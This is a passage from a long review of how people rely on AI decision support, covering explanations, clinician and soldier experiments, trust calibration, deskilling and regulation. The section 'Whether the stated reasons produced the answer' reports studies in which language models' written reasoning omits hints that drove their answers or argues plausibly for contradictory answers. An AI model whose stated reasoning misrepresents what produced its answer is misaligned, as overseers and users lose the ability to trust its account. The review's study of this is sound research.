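| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

The heat maps for the biased advice highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have made clinicians suspicious. Yet clinicians who saw them regained only about two of the 11 lost points, a difference that could be due to chance. Two thirds of the participants had not known that such models could be systematically biased, so many may not have realised what a strange heat map meant.

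Heat maps added little for specialists either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the software's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The experiment was one of only eight studies, out of 51, that the review rated at low risk of bias.

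Some heat maps also fail to reflect what drove the result. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced what image-reading networks had learned with random numbers. With some methods, the heat maps changed completely, as they should have. Other methods produced nearly the same maps as before, so their maps could reveal little about how the trained network had reached its result, and a doctor could not detect this problem by looking at a single map.

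### Reasons written by language models

A language model can generate explanations in ordinary sentences, which may be easier to check than a heat map. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on logic questions from the law-school test that Bansal and colleagues had used. The study had four groups of 20 people. Each person answered ten questions with advice that was wrong on four.

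| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | All answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the model's reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert's reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who saw the model's reasons corrected about 38 of 80 wrong answers, compared with 22 of 80 among those who saw only the answer. They were also the only group to do better than the model, which was right 60% of the time. This is a clear case of explanations helping people both accept right advice and reject wrong advice, though each group had only 20 people.

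The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people chose the missing piece of a pattern. Participants who read the model's reasons corrected only 16.2% of its wrong answers, the lowest share of any group that received advice, although the differences between groups could be due to chance. The results may differ because the model's reasons are harder to check on visual puzzles. The text of a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the reasons, so she can compare the two line by line. To check a written description of a visual pattern, she has to work out which shapes it refers to and then analyse the picture.

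In another of their experiments, 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. Participants' accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the model's answer, and was 49% when they also saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation.

Doctors may benefit from written reasoning too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) randomly assigned 101 physicians to diagnose radiology cases alone or with one of three kinds of advice from a language model. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were about 7% more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. That figure combines cases with right and wrong advice, so some of the gain may come from physicians accepting advice more often, as in the used-car experiment.

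### Length, fluency and wrong medical advice

The style of a written explanation can also persuade people. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Mark Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. People were better at judging the answers when the wording reflected how uncertain the model was.

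In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 308 people to answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the model supplied sources. Readers can notice a contradiction without knowing the answer, but a fluent, consistent explanation of a wrong answer gives them no such signal.

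A randomised trial in Pakistan measured how much wrong chatbot advice can harm doctors' diagnoses. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of them, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three cases. These physicians scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those whose recommendations were free of deliberate errors. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 24 points.

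*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) found a similar weakness among 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each participant judged 21 recommendations from a language model, 11 of them deliberately wrong. They accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about a sixth of the right ones. On average they reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, so they had some sense of the errors, but often not enough to reject the advice.

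The two experiments show that clinicians are vulnerable to plausible wrong advice despite their medical training, and even after training in AI. Neither compared advice with and without reasons, so they don't show how much of the harm came from the chatbot's reasons.

Rank may make wrong advice harder to reject. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026), 17 of 22 clinicians interviewed worried about AI that is wrong but seems confident. A consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistakes usually show, for instance through uncertainty in their voice, but that if AI is confidently wrong, "a junior doctor may not feel able to question it". This is much like the authority gradient between a captain and a first officer, except that the junior doctor cannot tell from the software's reaction whether it is safe to object.

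### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, and useful if it helps them achieve their goals. A fluent explanation can be plausible without being faithful. The experiments with clinicians and puzzle-solvers mostly concern usefulness.

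*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested the faithfulness of models' written reasoning by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it.

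On a ward, the hint might be a referring doctor's guess in the patient's notes. If that guess determined the chatbot's diagnosis but the explanation listed only symptoms and test results, a doctor would mistake the diagnosis for an independent second opinion.

Testing models with deliberate hints is artificial, and contradictions seem to be much rarer when models answer ordinary questions. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A. Some models tended to answer yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

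These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not apply to current models. Researchers also disagree about how to measure faithfulness, and Sun's thesis contributes a framework for testing whether existing measures are reliable.

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if the user can check its argument. Someone who verifies every step of a solution to a logic question has good grounds for accepting the answer, even if the model reached it another way. Faithfulness matters more when the user cannot verify the answer, as with a forecast that a patient will deteriorate overnight. The user then has to treat the stated reasons as evidence of how the system works, and they are worthless as evidence if the system did not use them.

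### Making people decide first

If people rarely check explanations on their own, a designer can try to make them think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked 199 people to choose ingredients that would reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to answer before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs led people to accept wrong advice less often than simply showing an explanation did.

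Vasconcelos and colleagues note that the designs also made people accept correct advice less often, and that participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chose its software by asking staff which version they preferred might therefore pick the one that protected them least from wrong advice.

In the student experiment by Spillner and colleagues, by contrast, the odds of accepting wrong advice were about 1.6 times as high for people who had to decide first. Explanations did not significantly change how much wrong advice people accepted in either group, but they slightly raised reported trust among those who decided first and lowered it among the rest.

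Spillner and colleagues think that people who had already spent time on a decision became more open to the advice, but they also cite an experiment in which veterinary radiologists agreed with software less often if they had to decide first. The radiologists may have responded differently because they have more confidence in their own judgement than online participants judging unfamiliar students. Cohen and colleagues' results from visual puzzles are consistent with this. The odds that someone would switch to conflicting advice were 42% lower for each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale.

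Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked 108 people to answer questions about planning meals for diabetes, first alone and then with AI advice. When the advice was wrong, people changed 94 of 203 right first answers to wrong ones, and only 19 of 283 wrong answers to right ones. Accuracy still rose overall, from about 65% to 68%, because the advice was right more than three quarters of the time.

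The experiment also compared six additions to the advice, including confidence levels and questions meant to make people reflect. But each group had only 18 people, and the paper's abstract and results section are inconsistent about which additions improved accuracy, so the experiment provides little help in choosing between them.

The evidence does not justify a general rule that people should decide before seeing the AI's advice. Deciding first may help experts who can form a sound opinion, as mammogram readers usually can, but do little for people whose first answer is close to a guess. An experiment that varied both expertise and the order of decisions in the same task could test this.

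### Validation instead of explanation

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that hospitals should demand test results rather than explanations. A heat map may show that part of a lung influenced a diagnosis of pneumonia, but it does not show whether the software responded to a sign of infection or to something irrelevant in the same place. Doctors tend to assume that the software used the feature they would have used themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation as more direct evidence that a system is safe. They point out that doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that the drugs work.

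Cynthia Rudin (2019) also rejects explanations added to opaque models, but she wants developers to replace the models with ones that people can follow directly, such as short lists of rules. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argues that an added explanation must sometimes be wrong about the model, since one that always matched it would make the original model unnecessary. She also argues that models people can follow are often just as accurate as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful measurements such as age and blood pressure.

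Understanding how a model works does not necessarily help people catch its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Participants who could see how the model worked were better at predicting its output, but no better at deciding when to follow it. They were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, possibly because the extra numbers distracted them.

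Defenders of explanation can reply that it sometimes reveals faults that validation misses. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) described a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Asthma patients in the data had died less often because hospitals had treated them more intensively. A test on other patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could then have denied asthma patients the treatment that had kept them alive. Doctors could find the fault because they could read what the model had learned.

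Bansal and colleagues cite this case as a successful use of explanation. Unlike in most of the experiments, experts examined the whole model before anyone used it, with no patient waiting. They also knew enough medicine to see at once that the pattern made no sense.

Another argument for explanation is that validation shows only how often the advice is right across a group of patients, while a doctor has to decide about one. But an explanation helps with that patient only if explanations of wrong advice look different from explanations of right advice, and few of the experiments with clinicians have shown that they do. Some defenders of explanation also argue that patients are owed reasons for decisions about them, however accurate those decisions are.

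*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) compared figures on an AI system's performance with two kinds of explanation: the contribution of each feature to the result, and similar cases. Each of the 121 participants diagnosed throat infections with AI advice and one of these three additions. Detection was about equally good in all three groups, averaging between 60% and 62% of infections, compared with 10% when participants used a standard clinical rule. No group received the advice alone, so the study can't show whether any of the additions helped.

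Practical advice to clinicians already tends to focus on validation. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) lists seven questions to ask before trusting an AI tool, including whether researchers studied similar patients and what happens when the model is wrong. None of them is about why the tool gave a particular result.

The evidence supports putting validation first. A hospital can use test results to reject a poor system or to find where a good one fails, without relying on tired staff to spot each error. Explaining the whole model to experts also helps, because the test data may contain the same flaw as the data used to build the model. Explaining each result to the user is worthwhile if the user can check the explanation faster than she could do the task.

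### What the law expects users to understand

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires elements of both explanation and validation. Providers of high-risk systems, a category that includes much medical software, must make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state each system's accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. The Act does not require a heat map or written reasons with every result.

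As originally passed, the Act applied these duties from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A postponement that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 moves these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on it. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), revised in January 2026, recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's logic, the data behind it and its validation results. Programs that read head scans and mammograms remain subject to FDA device regulation because the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images.

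Neither the FDA's guidance nor the AI Act governs software that selects military targets. The FDA regulates only medical products, and the AI Act explicitly excludes systems used solely for military purposes.

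## Learning by use: what practice with a fallible system teaches

The European Union's AI Act requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to understand its limits. Instructions can list some of these limits, but users discover many others on the job. Pilots learn how far to trust each other by working together, because the instruments soon show whose warning was right. People can learn how far to trust software through use only if it makes mistakes while they use it and they find out about them.

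### How trust falls and recovers

In the 1980s and 1990s, Bonnie Muir, John Lee and Neville Moray studied trust using a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Participants could run parts of the plant by hand or leave them to automatic controllers, and the researchers introduced faults to see how trust changed. Muir and Moray found that operators used the automation they trusted and preferred to work by hand when they distrusted it.

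A fault did not have its whole effect at once. John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that it went on affecting trust over several trials. Lee and See describe the change as exponential, with the largest drop straight after the fault and smaller ones later. The simplest equation that behaves like this is

*dT/dt = (C − T) / τ*

Here *T* is the user's trust, *C* is the level trust would settle at if the system kept performing as it does now, and *τ* is the time trust takes to move about 63% of the way to a new level. A user with a large *τ* adjusts slowly, and so will keep trusting a system for some time after it deteriorates and keep doubting it for some time after it is repaired.

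Trust also recovered slowly, and in one of the pasteurisation experiments it did not recover fully when the automation improved. Lee and Moray's operators could not see how an automatic controller performed after they switched to manual control, so they had little chance to notice that it was working again. Decision support, however, still shows its advice to people who don't follow it. A sceptical doctor can keep comparing the advice with what happens to her patients, unless she has started dismissing it without reading it.

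Recovery is not always incomplete. Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) repeated the pasteurisation experiments with students and concluded that trust can recover after people use the machine without errors for a while. The first of these replications had only 12 participants, so it is weak evidence of how complete the recovery usually is.

Trust depends on how predictable a fault is, as well as how large it is. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant error, which operators could learn to correct for. A fault in one controller also did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Such selective distrust helps people calibrate their reliance, since a doctor could learn to doubt software on small bleeds without doubting it on large ones.

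Early experience has a lasting effect on trust. People trust a system less if it starts badly and improves than if it starts well and gets worse. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, which may have sustained participants' trust in the supposed AI. What colleagues say can matter too. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, false alarms made people respond more slowly to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect. A new nurse may therefore start with her colleagues' opinion of an alert, even if they are wrong.

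Reliance does not always fall as much as trust does. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed participants to AI errors. In that experiment, reliance fell less than stated trust.

### Confidence in one's own skill

Whether people use a system also depends on how good they think they are without it. In Lee's experiments, a statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's general bias accounted for 61–87% of the variation in how much operators used the automatic controllers. This range is not directly comparable with the 6% that stated trust alone explained in the student experiment by Spillner and colleagues, because Lee's model used data from the same operators over time and included their individual biases.

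Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. The errors were probably easier to spot in the familiar city, and drivers there needed the aid less.

However, self-confidence can be misplaced. In another study they cite, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that copied their performance exactly. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) examined this problem in 249 people who answered logic questions with AI advice. Participants were right 56.9% of the time and the AI 66.7%. Those who overestimated their performance tended to rely on the AI too little.

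People need feedback on their own accuracy, as well as the system's, to judge when to follow its advice. A radiologist who learns about every mistake the software makes but seldom hears about the cancers she missed will tend to overrate her own judgement relative to the software's.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more. This can become a cycle in which people who check less see fewer of the system's errors and so trust it even more.

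High reliability can start the cycle. In experiments by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people who monitored a highly reliable system while doing other tasks often missed its failures. In a separate study, people whose only task was to monitor the automation detected almost all failures. Lee and See report that the problem persisted in repeats of the multitasking experiments with very experienced pilots and with infrequent faults.

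In their 2017 review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera tested whether automation bias occurs only when people are multitasking. They found 40 studies, six of them in health care, in which people could have checked the automation and done the task by hand. Automation bias also occurred when people had only one task, typically a diagnosis in which checking the advice took a lot of thought. The review suggests that the mental effort of checking is a cause. But few of the studies tested whether errors were significantly more common with automation than without it.

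*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment that Lyell, Coiera and others published the same year, complicates this explanation. Medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system whose alerts were sometimes missing or wrong. They made both omission and commission errors, but neither harder tasks nor interruptions made these errors more common. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, so removing the alerts would have lost this benefit.

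Other circumstances may make clinicians less watchful. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when a system has generally been reliable and they are doing several tasks at once near the end of a shift. Automation bias is reportedly strongest when the system labels a case normal. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites a review that found this bias especially pronounced for ambiguous cases or uncommon conditions. A clinician reading head scans overnight, most of them normal, could face nearly all of these circumstances together.

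Skipping a check can still be sensible. Suppose each check takes two minutes and would reveal any error. If the system is wrong once in eight cases, as Skitka's cockpit aid roughly was, users spend 16 minutes checking for each error they find. If it is wrong once in 1,000 cases, they spend more than 33 hours. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do and what else users could do with the time.

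Rare errors are also hard to learn from. Suppose a doctor has seen 100 correct results in a row. Software that is wrong once in 100 cases would produce such a run about 37% of the time, and software that is wrong once in 1,000 cases about 90% of the time. Her experience fits either system, although the first makes ten times as many errors. A hospital could tell the two systems apart by pooling the results of thousands of cases, but the pooled results would still understate the error rate if they included only the errors that staff had noticed.

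### Physicians who saw contrary evidence

Even frequent and immediate feedback may not be enough. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which 223 physicians decided whether to treat fictitious patients with a new drug. An AI had supposedly classified half of each physician's 60 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the physician immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

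In both experiments, recovery rates did not depend on the labels. In the first, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered. In the second, the drug did nothing, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the correct rating to be the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
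|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own treatment decisions made the AI's labels look right. At the average treatment rates, about 65% of the patients labelled highly sensitive would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the others, only because more of the first group got the drug. Counting recoveries under each label would therefore have seemed to confirm the labels. To find the mistake, a physician had to compare treated patients across the two groups.

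That cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap between the two ratings was just as large in the second experiment, where recovery did not depend on treatment. Physicians left about 19 of the 30 patients labelled less sensitive untreated, and on average about 13 of those 19 would have recovered without the drug. The physicians had evidence that the drug was useless but still rated it moderately effective.

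Vinas and colleagues asked only the 105 physicians in the first experiment how reliable the AI's classification had been. Their average rating was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Physicians who rated it more reliable did not treat patients significantly differently from the rest, so scepticism about the AI seems to have given little protection.

The experiments do not show that physicians deferred to AI in particular, because they did not compare AI labels with labels from a human expert. The same researchers had earlier found a similar pattern among internet users when the labels were not attributed to AI. The task was also artificial. In practice, doctors know a patient's history, and many use protocols that others have tested and that they have good reason not to question on the basis of a few cases.

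Doctors also have to treat patients while they learn. In the first experiment, withholding the drug was the only way to find out what happened without it, but each untreated patient's chance of recovery was 50 percentage points lower. Few doctors would run that test on their own patients. A clinical trial can compare treated and untreated patients systematically and with safeguards, which is a reason to validate a decision-support system before doctors start learning from it.

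### Showing reliability case by case

A system could instead show users where it tends to be wrong. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of doing this with 272 American adults, who judged from personal details whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right in 80% of cases. Participants did ten practice cases and 40 scored ones, and learned after each whether they had been right.

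| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 78.0% |
| Advice only | 79.0% |
| Advice and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Advice and the AI's confidence in this prediction | 82.5% |
| Advice, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

To produce the figure for similar people, the researchers trained a second program to group cases by how often the AI had been wrong about them. A participant might learn that the AI was right for 82.5% of people resembling the one on the screen.

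Only the two groups with information about the particular case did significantly better than people without AI. Telling participants that the AI was right 80% of the time made little difference, probably because that figure is the same for every case. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) use these results to argue that medical software should show doctors how well it has performed on similar past cases.

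The evidence for that recommendation is modest. The difference between showing accuracy for similar cases and showing only overall accuracy was 1.9 percentage points, about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The group without AI was recruited separately rather than randomly assigned. None of the participants were acting as doctors, and showing a confidence score helped at least as much as showing accuracy for similar cases.

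Gurney and colleagues also describe the figure for similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results do not fit this description well. For four of the AI's eight errors, the researchers had chosen cases where both the confidence score and the figure for similar cases were misleadingly high. Compared with people who saw only the advice, the odds of following this wrong advice were about 1.9 times as high for people who saw the figure for similar cases and 2.8 times as high for people who saw a confidence score. The difference between those who saw the figure and those who saw the score was not significant.

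On the other four errors, where the reliability figures were low, both groups followed the wrong advice less often than people who saw only the advice. Information about particular cases therefore helps people reject the errors it flags, but makes them more likely to accept the errors it misses. A hospital would need to test the reliability figures as carefully as the software.

Confidence scores also help only if people can do better than the system when it is unsure. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which confidence scores led people to accept confident advice more often but did not improve their decisions, because the cases that were hard for the AI were hard for them too. Another study it cites found that people's acceptance of advice depended more on the accuracy they observed than on the AI's stated confidence. Displaying confidence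 scores may therefore have little effect on staff whose experience with the system contradicts them.

### Training that includes failures

If ordinary use produces too few errors to learn from, trainers can add some. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). They had 24 people run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced wrong diagnoses, while the others only heard that the aid could be wrong. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the second, but still not completely.

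The training most clearly improved checking. People who followed a wrong diagnosis had generally checked less, but the experiment had too few participants to establish that the training prevented commission errors. Practice with wrong diagnoses also may not teach people to notice a missing alarm. In the pasteurisation experiments, distrust of one controller did not spread to others, and in Skitka's research, explaining automation bias to participants reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Trainers who want staff to catch missing alarms should probably include some in the exercises.

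Just telling people about possible system errors can also change how they check. *Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment on choosing job applicants with AI advice, gave one group this information. People in that group clicked an average of 22 times on one set of detailed pages, compared with 12 times in the control group. They also spent about half as long on the more general pages, so they seem to have shifted their attention to the details rather than just worked longer. Reminding people that they were responsible for the decision had much less effect.

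Seeing a system's weaknesses can make people reject its good advice too. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), participants examined how an AI reached its results and where it went wrong, an exercise meant to help them rely on it more appropriately. They relied on it less, but got no better at telling right advice from wrong. Across all groups, participants thought the AI was right on fewer than six tasks in ten, when it was right on eight. They were right 64% of the time themselves, so they would have done better by always following its advice.

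Training therefore has to show both where a system does well and where it fails. *Do as AI say* proposes that doctors start with a library of selected cases that demonstrate both, but does not specify what this should look like in practice. The cases would need to include errors in realistic proportions, or at least come with the true error rate. Otherwise, staff who had seen ten failures in an afternoon might conclude that the system was usually wrong.

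Another approach is to hand the task back to people occasionally. In a flight simulation that Lee and See describe, participants monitored an automated engine display while doing other tasks. Those who took over the monitoring themselves for ten minutes were substantially better at detecting automation failures afterwards. A radiology department could similarly have staff read some scans without software, which would also show whether they still can.

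### Losing the skill needed for checking

Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that a more advanced control system may make the human operator's contribution more crucial. Automation takes over routine work and leaves people the unusual cases, but people keep up the skills those cases demand by doing the routine work.

A small study of autism diagnosis shows why those skills matter. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave 21 clinicians written cases, half of them with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians who had completed their medical training were right two thirds of the time, and trainees were never right. Only about ten decisions involved a wrong suggestion, so these rates are very uncertain. The trainees were still acquiring the skill rather than losing it, and acquiring it may be harder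 if software makes the suggestion first.

The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark suspicious growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without it in the three months after.

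Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies performed without AI before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 performed without it afterwards. The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, though the data are compatible with a fall of anywhere from about 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. One interpretation is that they had become used to the software's marks and searched less carefully without them.

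But a comparison of two periods cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes. Venet Osmani, who researches clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Other critics doubted that three months was long enough for doctors to lose a skill they had developed over years.

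The results with the software are another reason for caution. In the second period, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the 28.4% they had found unaided in the first. The difference could be due to chance, but it would also fit a change in patients or workload that lowered detection with and without the software. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for a year, then have them all examine the same recordings unaided.

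Even if the fall was real, it might reflect a change of habit more than a loss of ability. Doctors who have stopped searching the edges of the screen could perhaps start again after a reminder, but those who no longer recognise a flat adenoma would need retraining. The Polish study cannot distinguish the two because it measured only how often doctors found an adenoma.

Evidence from pilots suggests that some skills last better than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Pilots who reported letting their minds wander during automated flight tended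 to do worse on these mental tasks.

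## AI targeting aids: experiments with soldiers and reports from Gaza and Iran

An officer who approves an air strike may never learn who was in the building, so officers learn less about targeting software from experience than pilots learn about their instruments. Armed forces have adopted the software anyway, and researchers have begun to test how soldiers respond to its advice. In these experiments, soldiers and cadets have mostly been wary of the advice or taken little notice of it. Reports from the wars in Gaza and Iran describe officers who relied heavily on the software and did little to check its output.

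### Telling cadets that a source has been tested

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues describe an experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some features were partly or fully hidden.

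After most answers, the cadets received advice that supposedly came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers told them either that this source had been extensively tested and trained on such images or that it was still being tested. For comparison, 702 civilians from nine countries, all 25 or younger and all of whom had attended university, had done the same task in 2022.

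| Source of the advice | Cadets changed their answer | Civilians changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| AI system | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a tested source as for an untested one, while testing made little difference to these civilians. Whether the advice came from a person or a machine made little difference to either group. The paper's summary statistics give overall rates about twice as high for both groups (14% for cadets and 23% for civilians), so the ratios are more reliable than the percentages.

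Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets match their trust to how well a source performs. But the researchers chose at random whether the advice would be right, so a source described as "tested" was wrong about half the time, as often as an untested one. The cadets had been right in 77% of practice rounds. If they did as well in the main task, advice that contradicted them was wrong about three times in four, however the source was described.

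The cadets were therefore responding to a claim of validation that they could not check. Believing such a claim is sensible if it is true, but it would presumably have the same effect if nobody had tested the software properly. An officer who hears that a system has been extensively tested still needs to know who tested it, on what kind of targets, and how often it was wrong.

### Which errors the cadets avoided

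Kahn and colleagues counted errors on the easier images, where participants could see enough to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer that the AI had recommended in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). The trial totals include trials when the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, after adjustment for differences such as age and sex.

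The cadets clearly resisted wrong advice better than the civilians, but the reason is uncertain. The civilians were right in only 52% of practice rounds, about what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for practice scores. But the cadets were also more likely to have studied science or engineering, and they took part three years later, when people had more experience with AI tools.

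Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presented the result as evidence that training makes cadets suitably sceptical. The experiment had no group of untrained cadets, so it did not test this claim, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The experiment also did not measure omission errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

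The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. These figures seem to include trials in which people already agreed with the advice. The AI would have been right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, and the paper counts 229 of those, almost nine in ten, as rejections. Cadets who were usually right themselves can't have disagreed with correct advice that often. Most of these "rejections" were probably cadets keeping a correct answer that the AI had confirmed, so the figures are poor evidence of algorithm aversion in either group.

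### Israeli personnel and proposed strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close replica of an AI system that recommends targets in real operations. Participants received information from either the replica or human intelligence officers, then decided whether to approve strikes.

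In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from people rather than AI. The gap was widest when a strike was likely to cause a lot of civilian harm, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. A reader's comment on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post, *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes the added detail as three points of source data shown with each proposed strike. According to the same comment, men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes.

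The researchers call the reluctance "algorithm aversion", but that label may not fit, because they measured approval without establishing which strikes were justified. Participants may have wanted stronger evidence when more civilians were at risk, and may have regarded a machine's recommendation as weaker evidence than an officer's. Their reluctance would be good judgement if the real system makes more mistakes than the officers do.

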